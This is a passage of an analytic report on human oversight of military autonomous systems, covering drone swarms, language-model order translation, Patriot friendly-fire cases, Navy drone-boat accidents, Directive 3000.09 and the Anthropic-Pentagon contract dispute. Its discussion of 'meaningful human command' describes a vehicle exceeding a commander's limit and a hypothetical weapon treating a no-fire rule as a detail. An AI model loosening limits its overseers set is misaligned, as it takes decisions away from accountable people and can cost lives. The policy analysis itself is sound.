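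Self-reported workload is a weak measure on its own. EIN Presswire's *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system* describes an experiment in which soldiers tried eight controllers for remotely driven vehicles. Some preferred one type but performed better with another. Self-reports could also be misleading in strike decisions, because an operator who approves everything the software suggests may feel less strain than one who checks each picture. A low workload score could therefore be a sign of poor supervision.

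### Live warheads and larger swarms

Companies have gone further than the laboratories in testing one operator with live weapons. Auterion says a single operator commanded three strike drones that destroyed three targets at Camp Blanding, Florida, on 13 January 2026. It calls this the first live-fire demonstration by any company in which one person made several lethal strikes with small, expendable drones.

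Each drone ran Nemyx, Auterion's swarm software, which lets drones exchange messages and organise an attack according to set priorities. Janes reports that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of lethal force. Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) adds that each drone would pursue its task even if it lost all contact with the operator. As with the Shrike, the operator could not call off a drone that had lost its link.

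Auterion has also coordinated larger groups. Its software ran a swarm of 20 small quadcopters during a military exercise in Hawaii in November 2025. Janes reports that in a demonstration in Munich that December, the software coordinated ten aircraft from three manufacturers: eight short-range attack drones and two fixed-wing aircraft. The Munich demonstration is good evidence that the software can run on different airframes. Neither event shows how many separate decisions about force an operator could make.

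Swarm Aero (2026), an American company, reports a similar test at a US Navy exercise in Key West, Florida. One operator used its Legion software to direct air and sea machines from finding a target through to checking the damage. The exercise involved seven kinds of machine and dozens of sensors, and all three live shots hit. Three shots are too few to establish a hit rate, since a system that missed half the time would hit with all three in one test out of eight.

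These demonstrations tested coordination and, to a small extent, accuracy. Like the Fort Knox trial, they gave the operator little reason to refuse a strike. The organisers could test the operator's judgement by including targets that become unlawful after approval, then increasing the number of drones and counting how many of those strikes the operator fails to cancel.

Chinese state media have claimed that one soldier can supervise about 200 drones. It is believable that this many could fly at once, since OFFSET's final exercise reached 200 vehicles, though 60 of them were simulated and two commanders shared the job. The claim that one soldier could control them all is much weaker. If each drone asked for one 20-second strike decision in an hour, the soldier would face 67 minutes of work. For one soldier to manage, the drones would have to ask very rarely, a single approval would have to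 cover many of them, or the drones would have to attack without asking. Each option gives the soldier a different amount of control, and it is unclear from the number alone which one China has in mind.

### Giving orders in ordinary language

Spoken or typed orders are one way to shorten interaction time, because a sentence is quicker than a series of menus. MITRE's *Intuitive Control of Robotic Systems Could Revolutionize Combat* describes an earlier approach, in which one person directed three robots from a tablet during the COVID-19 pandemic. The user confirmed a threat that a drone had found, and two other robots intercepted it. The team could set up a new mission in 10 to 15 minutes, but a soldier under fire needs to do this in seconds.

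A language model can translate an operator's order into tasks for individual machines. It receives the order, a map, and a list of the available machines and their condition. It breaks the order into tasks and assigns each one to a machine in a fixed format that gives a place, an action and a condition for stopping. Conventional software can then reject impossible tasks, such as a flight beyond a drone's range. Each machine's autonomy stack works out how to carry out the task it is given.

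In August 2026, the Army Research Laboratory showed research in Maryland that included technology for directing teams of air and ground robots in natural language and interpreting the operator's intent, ExecutiveGov reports. The robots share what they find through semantic maps, which label the objects in a scene and record their shape. The laboratory is also developing COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool that generates courses of action for officers to compare. Its manager, Amar Marathe, considers communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific hurdle, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. The tool therefore lets leaders express their intent by drawing on a shared map as well as by writing.

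Scout AI, which developed the Fury driving system, applied the idea to weapons in a 2026 demonstration. A language model turned an order to destroy a truck into tasks for a ground vehicle and two explosive drones. Anthropic, which develops general-purpose models of this kind, is in a dispute with the Pentagon over them.

Even a short order can become ambiguous. Suppose a commander sees one truck in a reconnaissance photograph and types "destroy the truck east of the airfield". By the time the drones arrive, there are two trucks there, and one is delivering medicine. The model could query the commander, select the truck that better matches the order, or send a drone to each. Only the first option returns the decision to a person, and it fails if the link is down.

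Verbs can also be ambiguous. "Clear the houses by the river" might mean search them, evacuate the residents or attack whoever is inside. A soldier would usually know from the briefing which one the commander intended. A language model might infer it from previous orders, but it might also produce a fluent plan based on the wrong meaning. When several robots take their tasks from the same plan, they all act on that mistake, whereas at least one of ten human squad leaders would probably radio back to ask.

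The ambiguity also affects how law and policy classify the system. If the commander identifies one truck and the software follows it, a person has selected the target. If the software chooses between two trucks that both fit the description, it has partly selected the target. The system could meet Lundgren and Wood's definition of an autonomous weapon system even though the attack began with an explicit human order.

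Designers can reduce the danger by making the software show its interpretation before anything moves. If the order is to destroy a truck, the operator needs to see the chosen truck marked on a current picture, the drones assigned to it, and what they will do if the truck moves or if they lose contact. A paraphrase such as "I will destroy the truck east of the airfield" isn't enough, because it repeats the ambiguity of the order. Checking all this takes time and uses some of the attention that the spoken order saved.

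### From human control to human command

If one person can't follow every robot, an army can limit the number of robots or change what it expects of the person. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the expectations. It would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", in which a machine acts independently within a commander's intent. Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023 for a different scheme, in which people would approve bounded actions in advance, much as patients record their wishes about future medical care.

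Hepworth and colleagues draw four common elements of meaningful human control from earlier research. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. Engineers have to design and test the system so that it behaves predictably and reliably. An accountability framework has to cover the system from design to retirement.

The proposal keeps training, testing and accountability but relaxes the requirement for intervention. Its proponents argue that an enemy can jam a permanent link, and that waiting for a person sacrifices the speed that the army bought the machine for. They also point out that Western armies already work by mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves the method to them. A general still has meaningful authority over a platoon without approving each step.

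An invented medical evacuation illustrates the idea. A commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2 or 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a message, but it does not get through and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is already partway round, and approves.

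Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, which it probably is for an ambulance. Waiting in the woods for a signal could have killed the patient, and any sensible human driver would also have gone around the tree.

But the same story supports the objection that command is a lower standard than control. The commander set a limit, the vehicle exceeded it, and the approval came too late to affect the decision. If the case involved a missile instead of a patient, and the limit were an order not to fire within 200 metres of a clinic, a robot that had lost its link might likewise treat stopping an enemy convoy as the commander's real purpose and the 200 metres as a detail. The commander could approve or condemn the shot afterwards, but could not undo it. Article 36's demand that a person start each individual attack by a positive action would rule out such a shot.

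The comparison with human subordinates is also imperfect. Mission command works partly because a lieutenant who abuses the freedom it gives can lose that command or go to prison, whereas a court can't punish a robot. Hepworth and colleagues accept that commanders and machines cannot trust each other as people do, but suggest that a commander's confidence in a tested machine can be enough. They also say that a chain of human responsibility always exists. A chain of command can show who sent the robot, but that person may not have been able to foresee how the software would weigh the mission against the limit.

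Their case against the older idea of meaningful human control is also too quick. They say it assumes a commander who micromanages a machine with little autonomy, but their own definition of it does not require remote control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions already allow control from a distance. A well-designed command system could meet these conditions, and then the new name would add little. A system that fails them should not qualify as "meaningful" under either name.

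The practical disagreement is over which limits a machine may relax when it cannot reach anyone. Hepworth and colleagues describe delegating local control within certified bounds, yet their vehicle loosens one of the commander's limits to complete its mission. An army could write orders that leave journey time, speed and route flexible but fix the permitted area, the types of target and the need for approval before firing, even if the link fails. A robot that reached one of the fixed limits would have to hold its fire, even if that meant failing the mission. Armies would lose some of the speed and resistance to jamming that make command attractive, and the loss would be greatest for weapons.

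## Two control failures: Patriot missiles in 2003 and US Navy drone boats in 2025

In March and April 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Both times, the crew could have held their fire but accepted a wrong classification and decided to launch. During US Navy tests off California in June and July 2025, one drone boat capsized a support boat and another hit a stalled drone boat. The support boat's captain knew what was going wrong but had no way to stop it.

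### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit the Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. It was at about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres) and had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry, reconstructs what the Patriot crew saw.

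The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer classifies objects by comparing their flight paths and other characteristics with stored criteria, and the Tornado's descent matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The screen showed the symbol for such a missile heading straight for the battery. Patriot also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and launched in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

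The board named eight contributory factors. The Patriot's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

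The crew also had limited information about the airspace because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. With more information about the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

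The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The airmen did not know about the fault, so they could not follow the procedures for flying home without IFF. The board counted as another factor that the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler IFF query that all coalition aircraft used. But if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, it would not have responded to a Mode 1 query either.

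### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, two F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk from near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes US Central Command's finding that a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the air defence command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target.

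The operators at all three posts grew "increasingly confident" as the reports came in. The command centre ordered two missiles launched, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Central Command's summary does not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile, and the Post does not report how long they had to decide. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that Robert Riggs, a reporter who had accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles.

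The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, examined both incidents. Its public summary lists three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software.

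That last finding seems to conflict with the British account, in which the crew launched the missile, but both are probably right. The computer detected the aircraft, classified it and presented it as a threat, which left the crew only the final decision. The crew was formally in the loop, but its screen showed the aircraft as a missile rather than an unidentified object.

### Why most alarms can be false

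In the earlier example of a farming district, harmless objects caused just over half of the software's reports. The share is much higher when real targets are rarer. Suppose one track in 1,000 is hostile, and the system flags 99 per cent of hostile tracks and 1 per cent of friendly ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 friendly tracks. The share of alarms that are right is

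$$p = \frac{99}{99 + 999} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 per cent. An operator who has heard that the system is "99 per cent accurate" may believe every alarm, although ten out of eleven are false.

In Iraq, real targets were rarer still. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With the error rates above, only about 2 per cent of alarms would have been correct. Patriot and its crews did far better, firing on two friendly aircraft rather than hundreds, but those two still made up 18 per cent of the eleven targets. The Defense Science Board pointed out that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could kill someone.

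Alarms of the type that the Tornado set off may have been even less likely to be real. Neither the British nor the American summary mentions a real anti-radiation missile aimed at a Patriot battery. If Iraq fired none, every alarm of that type was false, however accurate the computer was overall.

A second alarm helps if it comes from a source that fails for different reasons. With the same invented rates, two alarms with independent errors would be right about 91 per cent of the time, but the figure stays at 9 per cent if the second source always repeats the first one's mistakes. The batteries near Karbala used the same type of system and learned of each other's reports, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the operators thought.

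### Automation bias and its experiments

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission or commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example about a vehicle that the software missed. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Patriot as its example of commission. It traces the problem to the organisation, because the US Army had taught its Patriot crews to favour the system's judgement, whereas the Navy taught crews of its Aegis air-defence system to favour human judgement.

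The word "bias" is slightly unfair to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because it implies that they trusted the machine more than the evidence justified. They had a missile symbol, an unanswered query, a minute to decide and good reason to fear for their own lives. Nothing on the screen suggested that the computer was wrong, so a more sceptical crew might have waited but would have had little to check. Most of the unjustified trust was in the criteria, the training and the rules of engagement, which other people had written before the war.

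Experiments can show more clearly when people trust a machine too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to do a military identification task. Participants gave a first answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This design can show when people abandon a correct answer because of bad advice and when they reject good advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

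Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. People who knew a little about AI showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. This pattern is worrying for armies that teach soldiers to use terminal guidance in a day or less. But the participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, so the result may not apply directly to soldiers.

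The best recent evidence on future officers is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. West Point teaches them about AI and high-stakes decisions, which may explain the difference, but people who choose a military academy may already differ from others.

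The setting was also very unlike a Patriot battery, since no lives depended on the answers. Cadets could earn a tiny amount of course credit for the survey, which typically took 12 minutes, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Training can also make the problem worse. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained and had learned in training to trust the system.

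Better software will not necessarily reduce the bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Distrusting an automated system can also be deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

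In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both people aboard ejected safely (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). A command investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*). Relying more on human judgement does not help much if the humans are badly prepared or their equipment is broken.

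### The capsized towboat

The drone-boat accidents happened while the Pentagon was trying to buy thousands of drones quickly through a $1 billion programme called Replicator. The programme included the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot (five-metre) uncrewed boat built by BlackSea Technologies. L3Harris and Anduril had each written rival autonomy software to drive it, and on 23 June 2025 the Navy was preparing to test GARCs with each company's product.

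Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the fullest account, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Support boats were towing the GARCs, engines in neutral, out of Channel Islands Harbor. A safety lock was supposed to keep the GARCs' autonomy mode off until they were well out to sea. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on a GARC with L3Harris software, and its autonomy mode came on.

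In that mode, the GARC had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, but a line still tied it to the towboat. The line was almost certainly shorter than 80 metres, so the GARC could not get far enough away. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The GARC then turned back at high speed. A second captain steered a boat into its path, and a third towboat picked up the first captain, who was not seriously injured. The episode lasted three minutes.

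At first, a Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a human or a technical fault had caused it, according to *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The safety investigation that Manson describes later found the operator's mistake. L3Harris said that the operator was not its employee and that its software had controlled machines from several manufacturers.

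The mistake explains why the lock was off, but not what then switched the GARC into autonomy mode or why it turned back. The boat apparently received and accepted a valid message, so the connection between dock and boat worked. But the design had no safeguard to stop someone on the dock from unlocking a boat that was still under tow, and the towboat's captain, who was in the most danger, had no control over it.

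### The collision

The collision came a few weeks later. Reuters obtained videos and reported on 20 August 2025 that one drone boat had stalled during a Navy test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its right side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The stalled boat appears to have been a Corsair, made by BlackSea's rival Saronic, and the one that hit it a GARC, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

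A person with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This is the best public explanation of the collision, but it comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. Reuters does not identify whose software was controlling either boat. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, later paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. The pause shows that the unit had concerns, but it does not establish that L3Harris caused the collision.

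In May 2025, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and went idle, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "potential for loss of life" if nobody immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. Anduril replied that the failures reported in the press were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

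Anduril's reply is a fair point about testing, which is supposed to expose faults. But the sailors were complaining about a danger to people in the exercise, which a low failure rate does not rule out. The boats stopped, which designers often choose as the safe response to a fault, but a stopped boat on open water drifts and other boats can hit it.

### What the Navy did next

After the capsizing, the Navy halted the training for a safety review and added procedures. Engineers fitted the drone boats with a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. Rival companies also began sharing safety lessons. These changes are sensible, and the button directly addresses the dock operator's mistake. However, Manson does not say whether a towboat's captain can now stop a drone boat that is already moving.

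The Navy also reorganised its buying in December 2025, when it set up a single office for robotic and autonomous systems to bring together 47 separate programmes, according to Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, had recommended managing these systems together in a classified report in March 2025, before the capsizing and the collision, so the reform was not simply a response to them. But it addresses a related weakness. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* explains that technologies shared by all kinds of uncrewed machines had no specific home in the Navy and too few resources. One such technology is software that connects one company's boat to another's program.

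Both types of boat have since done more dangerous work. In July 2026 US forces used three Corsairs to strike a maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, their first use of sea drones in combat. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that a GARC took part in sinking an old warship off Hawaii on 17 July, less than 13 months after the capsizing. The Navy clearly trusts the boats more than it did in 2025, but without figures for faults per hour at sea, outsiders cannot tell how much of that trust is justified.

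### Which remedies would have helped

More time would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer was likely to change its classification as the aircraft descended. But waiting would have been risky, since a crew that delays while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may die. More time would have done little for the captain of the towboat, who needed a way to cut the GARC's engine. At 22 knots, a typical speed for a GARC, the boat covers 80 metres in seven seconds, so a supervisor who was busy with the stalled boat could easily miss the chance to prevent the collision.

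Independent information from outside the Patriot system, such as flight plans or data from another type of sensor, would have helped the Patriot crews most. With a link to battalion headquarters, the crew that fired on the Tornado might have learned that friendly aircraft were returning to the base. But the F/A-18 case shows that a link is not enough, since the crews at three connected posts shared the same error and grew more certain of it. The simplest check might have been the one that the British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended, in which a controller queries every aircraft's IFF after take-off and confirms that it answers. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado's IFF had answered any query during the mission, so this check would probably have exposed the fault hours before the crew flew home.

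A stop command would have added little to the Patriot crew's control, because the crew could already prevent the launch by doing nothing. It could have prevented the towboat accident if it had worked without the autonomy software and someone had tested it before leaving the dock. TORC's older conversion kits for ground vehicles included a separate stop transmitter. In the collision, a stop command would have had to reach the moving GARC, because the Corsair had already stopped.

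The GARC also needed a clear hand-over of control. Until someone removed the tow line, only the towboat captain should have been able to release the safety lock. A supplier's interface document could record that rule, but the Navy would have to impose it on the boat maker, the software company and the dock operator. The hand-over was already clear in the F/A-18 case, but the batteries were wrong in what they reported to the command centre, and the command centre was wrong when it gave the order.

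The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot. This was reasonable for a war with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, though the board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need a more automatic system. But more control without better information would have left the crew that attacked the Tornado with the same symbol and the same unanswered query. Run-time assurance, an automatic protection in which a simple program overrides a complex one at a safety limit, would have helped the towboat only if engineers had chosen a limit that made sense while the GARC was under tow. The GARC capsized the towboat while attempting to comply with the 80-metre rule, which itself looks like a safety limit.

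## The US directive on autonomous weapons and its rewriting in 2026

Engineers and officers had chosen Patriot's classification criteria long before the crew in Kuwait had to act on them. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, contains the main American rules on who checks such choices in advance for autonomous weapons. Because the directive is policy rather than law, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, and it is unclear whether a new version has come out. Congress may write some of the 2023 rules into law, but by 3 December 2026 its leaders had not released the text of a final defence bill.

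### What the directive demands of people

The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to attack only targets an operator has selected. The glossary defines "operator" and "fielding" but not "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew facing a dozen missiles has seconds to respond, whereas a drone crew watching a parked truck may have an hour.

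The directive covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and sets out how officials can approve them. It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the automation-bias experiments and was the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

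The Pentagon has made the same mistake. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cited the directive for the claim that an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not require this. The official may have been describing current practice, but the Pentagon could change that practice without changing the directive.

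The directive allows people to exercise judgment well before a weapon fires. A commander who knows how the weapon behaves and chooses its area, time and type of target may have exercised enough judgment. This is close to Roorda's view that proper targeting procedures before launch can suffice, but it falls short of Article 36's demand for control over each attack.

Some rules apply to every weapon the directive covers. An attack has to stay within the time and area the commander intended, and a weapon that can't do this must break off or ask the operator. The operator's screen has to make clear which actions the person performs and which the machine does. Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

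### The two senior reviews

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops receive them. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest American military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports the officials.

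At the first review, the officials have to verify that the design leaves room for human judgment, takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps the likelihood and consequences of failure low. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, tests must have measured the weapon's performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. There must also be a system to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings or input data, and lawyers must have completed their review.

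Formal development begins only after early design work, so a company that builds prototypes quickly can demonstrate an autonomous weapon before any senior official has reviewed it. But "fielding" covers all operational use, including the use of prototypes, and excludes only tests, exercises and experiments. The Army therefore could not avoid the second review by calling an autonomous weapon's use in combat an experiment.

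In cases of "urgent military need", however, any of the officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. Since the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days of issuing it. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and may include a classified annex, according to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Congress may therefore learn of a waived weapon a month after troops start using it.

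Outsiders know very little about how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the process. When the group's researchers and other campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. The lack of known reviews could mean that a strict process deterred developers, that approvals were classified, or that programme offices had deemed their weapons exempt.

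### A drone, a gun and a vehicle

The Shrike, which follows an object its pilot has marked, would count as semi-autonomous if American forces used it. The directive lists terminal guidance among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may have, and such weapons need no senior review. The pilot doesn't have to keep control until impact, because the category also includes "fire and forget" missiles. A fibre-optic drone that its pilot steers all the way is probably outside the directive, since the text excludes munitions that an operator guides manually and gives wire-guided ones as an example.

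A weapon's category depends on what it is intended to do. If the Shrike's tracker switched from a truck to a van, that would be an "unintended engagement", but the drone would still be semi-autonomous. If an update let the drone find its own targets, it would become a modified version of a non-autonomous weapon and would need both reviews.

The exemption is harder to apply to a drone that already has both functions, because it covers only weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function" as autonomous weapons. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A programme office could argue that nobody intends to use the autonomous function, so no review is needed. It would have to document that conclusion, but the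 directive doesn't require it to publish the document.

The directive is also hard to apply to groups of targets. An operator may select a single tank or "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not a general class such as all tanks of one model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could be up to 10 kilometres away, somewhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. A swarm that attacks every tank it finds there may hit some that were never in the formation the operator chose. Unless a second drone has followed the original tanks, such a swarm looks much more like an autonomous weapon, though the directive doesn't settle whether it is one.

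A gun that protects an air base from small attack drones may use software to detect a drone, aim and fire, while a soldier watches and can stop it. This gun is an autonomous weapon by the directive's definition, but it needs no senior review. The directive exempts weapons that an operator supervises, that fire at equipment instead of people, and that defend an occupied base against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. The exemption exists because a soldier with ten drones only seconds away cannot approve ten separate shots. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles.

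The patrol robot with the ten-second veto would still need both reviews because it fires at people near the fence, even if it used the same gun, camera and supervisor as the anti-drone weapon.

Exempt weapons can also kill people by mistake. The Patriot system identified a Tornado with two airmen aboard as an incoming missile, and an automatic gun could make the same error with a crewed aircraft. The exemption removes the senior reviews, leaving testing, training and legal review to catch such an error.

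Finally, if the Army armed one of DARPA's off-road vehicles and let it attack any enemy vehicle it recognised in a corridor, without an operator approving each shot, it would need both reviews. The arrangement at Fort Knox was semi-autonomous because the operator approved each shot. The officials would have to ask what keeps the vehicle inside the corridor, when it stops searching and how it tells a tank from a tractor. They could still approve it, since the directive calls for the risk of unintended attacks to be at "acceptable levels" but sets no numerical limit.

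A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. This is the rule that matters most for portable systems. Moving an approved autonomy stack from a desert vehicle to a boat would probably require a new review. A small monthly software update might not, even though twelve of them could together change the weapon's behaviour more than the move would. Human Rights Watch asked for clarity about who decides whether a review is necessary. The working group can advise on this only when asked.

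The directive does not cover the unarmed version of the vehicle or a navigation kit on a supply truck. Its rules begin to apply when someone plans to turn the truck into a weapon.

### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic's refusal

In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force across the whole military. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon also adopted a policy requiring suppliers to let it deploy their AI models for "any lawful use", and implied that it would reconsider its own earlier restraints. Since the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, a contract on those terms could cover software in a weapon that chooses its own targets.

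Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using, rejected the change. It wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that the company had to allow any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. The dispute escalated in February and March. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude and that Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, but AP's June account gives no outcome, and it is unclear where the litigation now stands.

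The case for the Pentagon's position is that a government chosen by voters, rather than a software company, should decide how the military acts within the law. Soldiers also need to know that a tool will work when they depend on it. During the war in Ukraine, for example, the Ukrainians complained that SpaceX, which controls the Starlink service, had restricted fast-moving terminals without warning. CSIS similarly argues that the government should own the software that coordinates drones, so that chief executives' decisions and companies' damaged reputations cannot interfere with it.

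One argument for the supplier is that a limit written into a contract, unlike a switch that turns the software off during a battle, is known to the Pentagon before the sale, so it can buy elsewhere. The developer may also know better than the customer where a model fails. A developer who is sure that a model cannot reliably tell soldiers from farmers has a good reason not to sell it for that purpose. Finally, allowing "any lawful use" leaves the Pentagon to decide, at least initially, what is lawful.

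The Pentagon's argument is strongest against a company that could cut off a system in use. It is weaker against a limit agreed in advance, as long as other suppliers exist. If only two or three companies made good enough models and all of them refused, private firms would in effect be setting military policy. That had not happened by May 2026, when the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks (ExecutiveGov, *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*). One supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard for the public, because the military can turn to another.

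"Fully autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, as Just Security points out, so the disagreement between the two sides may have been narrower or wider than their words suggest. NOTUS relays reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war against Iran. If officers selected the targets, this use fell outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, and a contract that banned only such weapons would have allowed it.

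### The targeting doctrine of April

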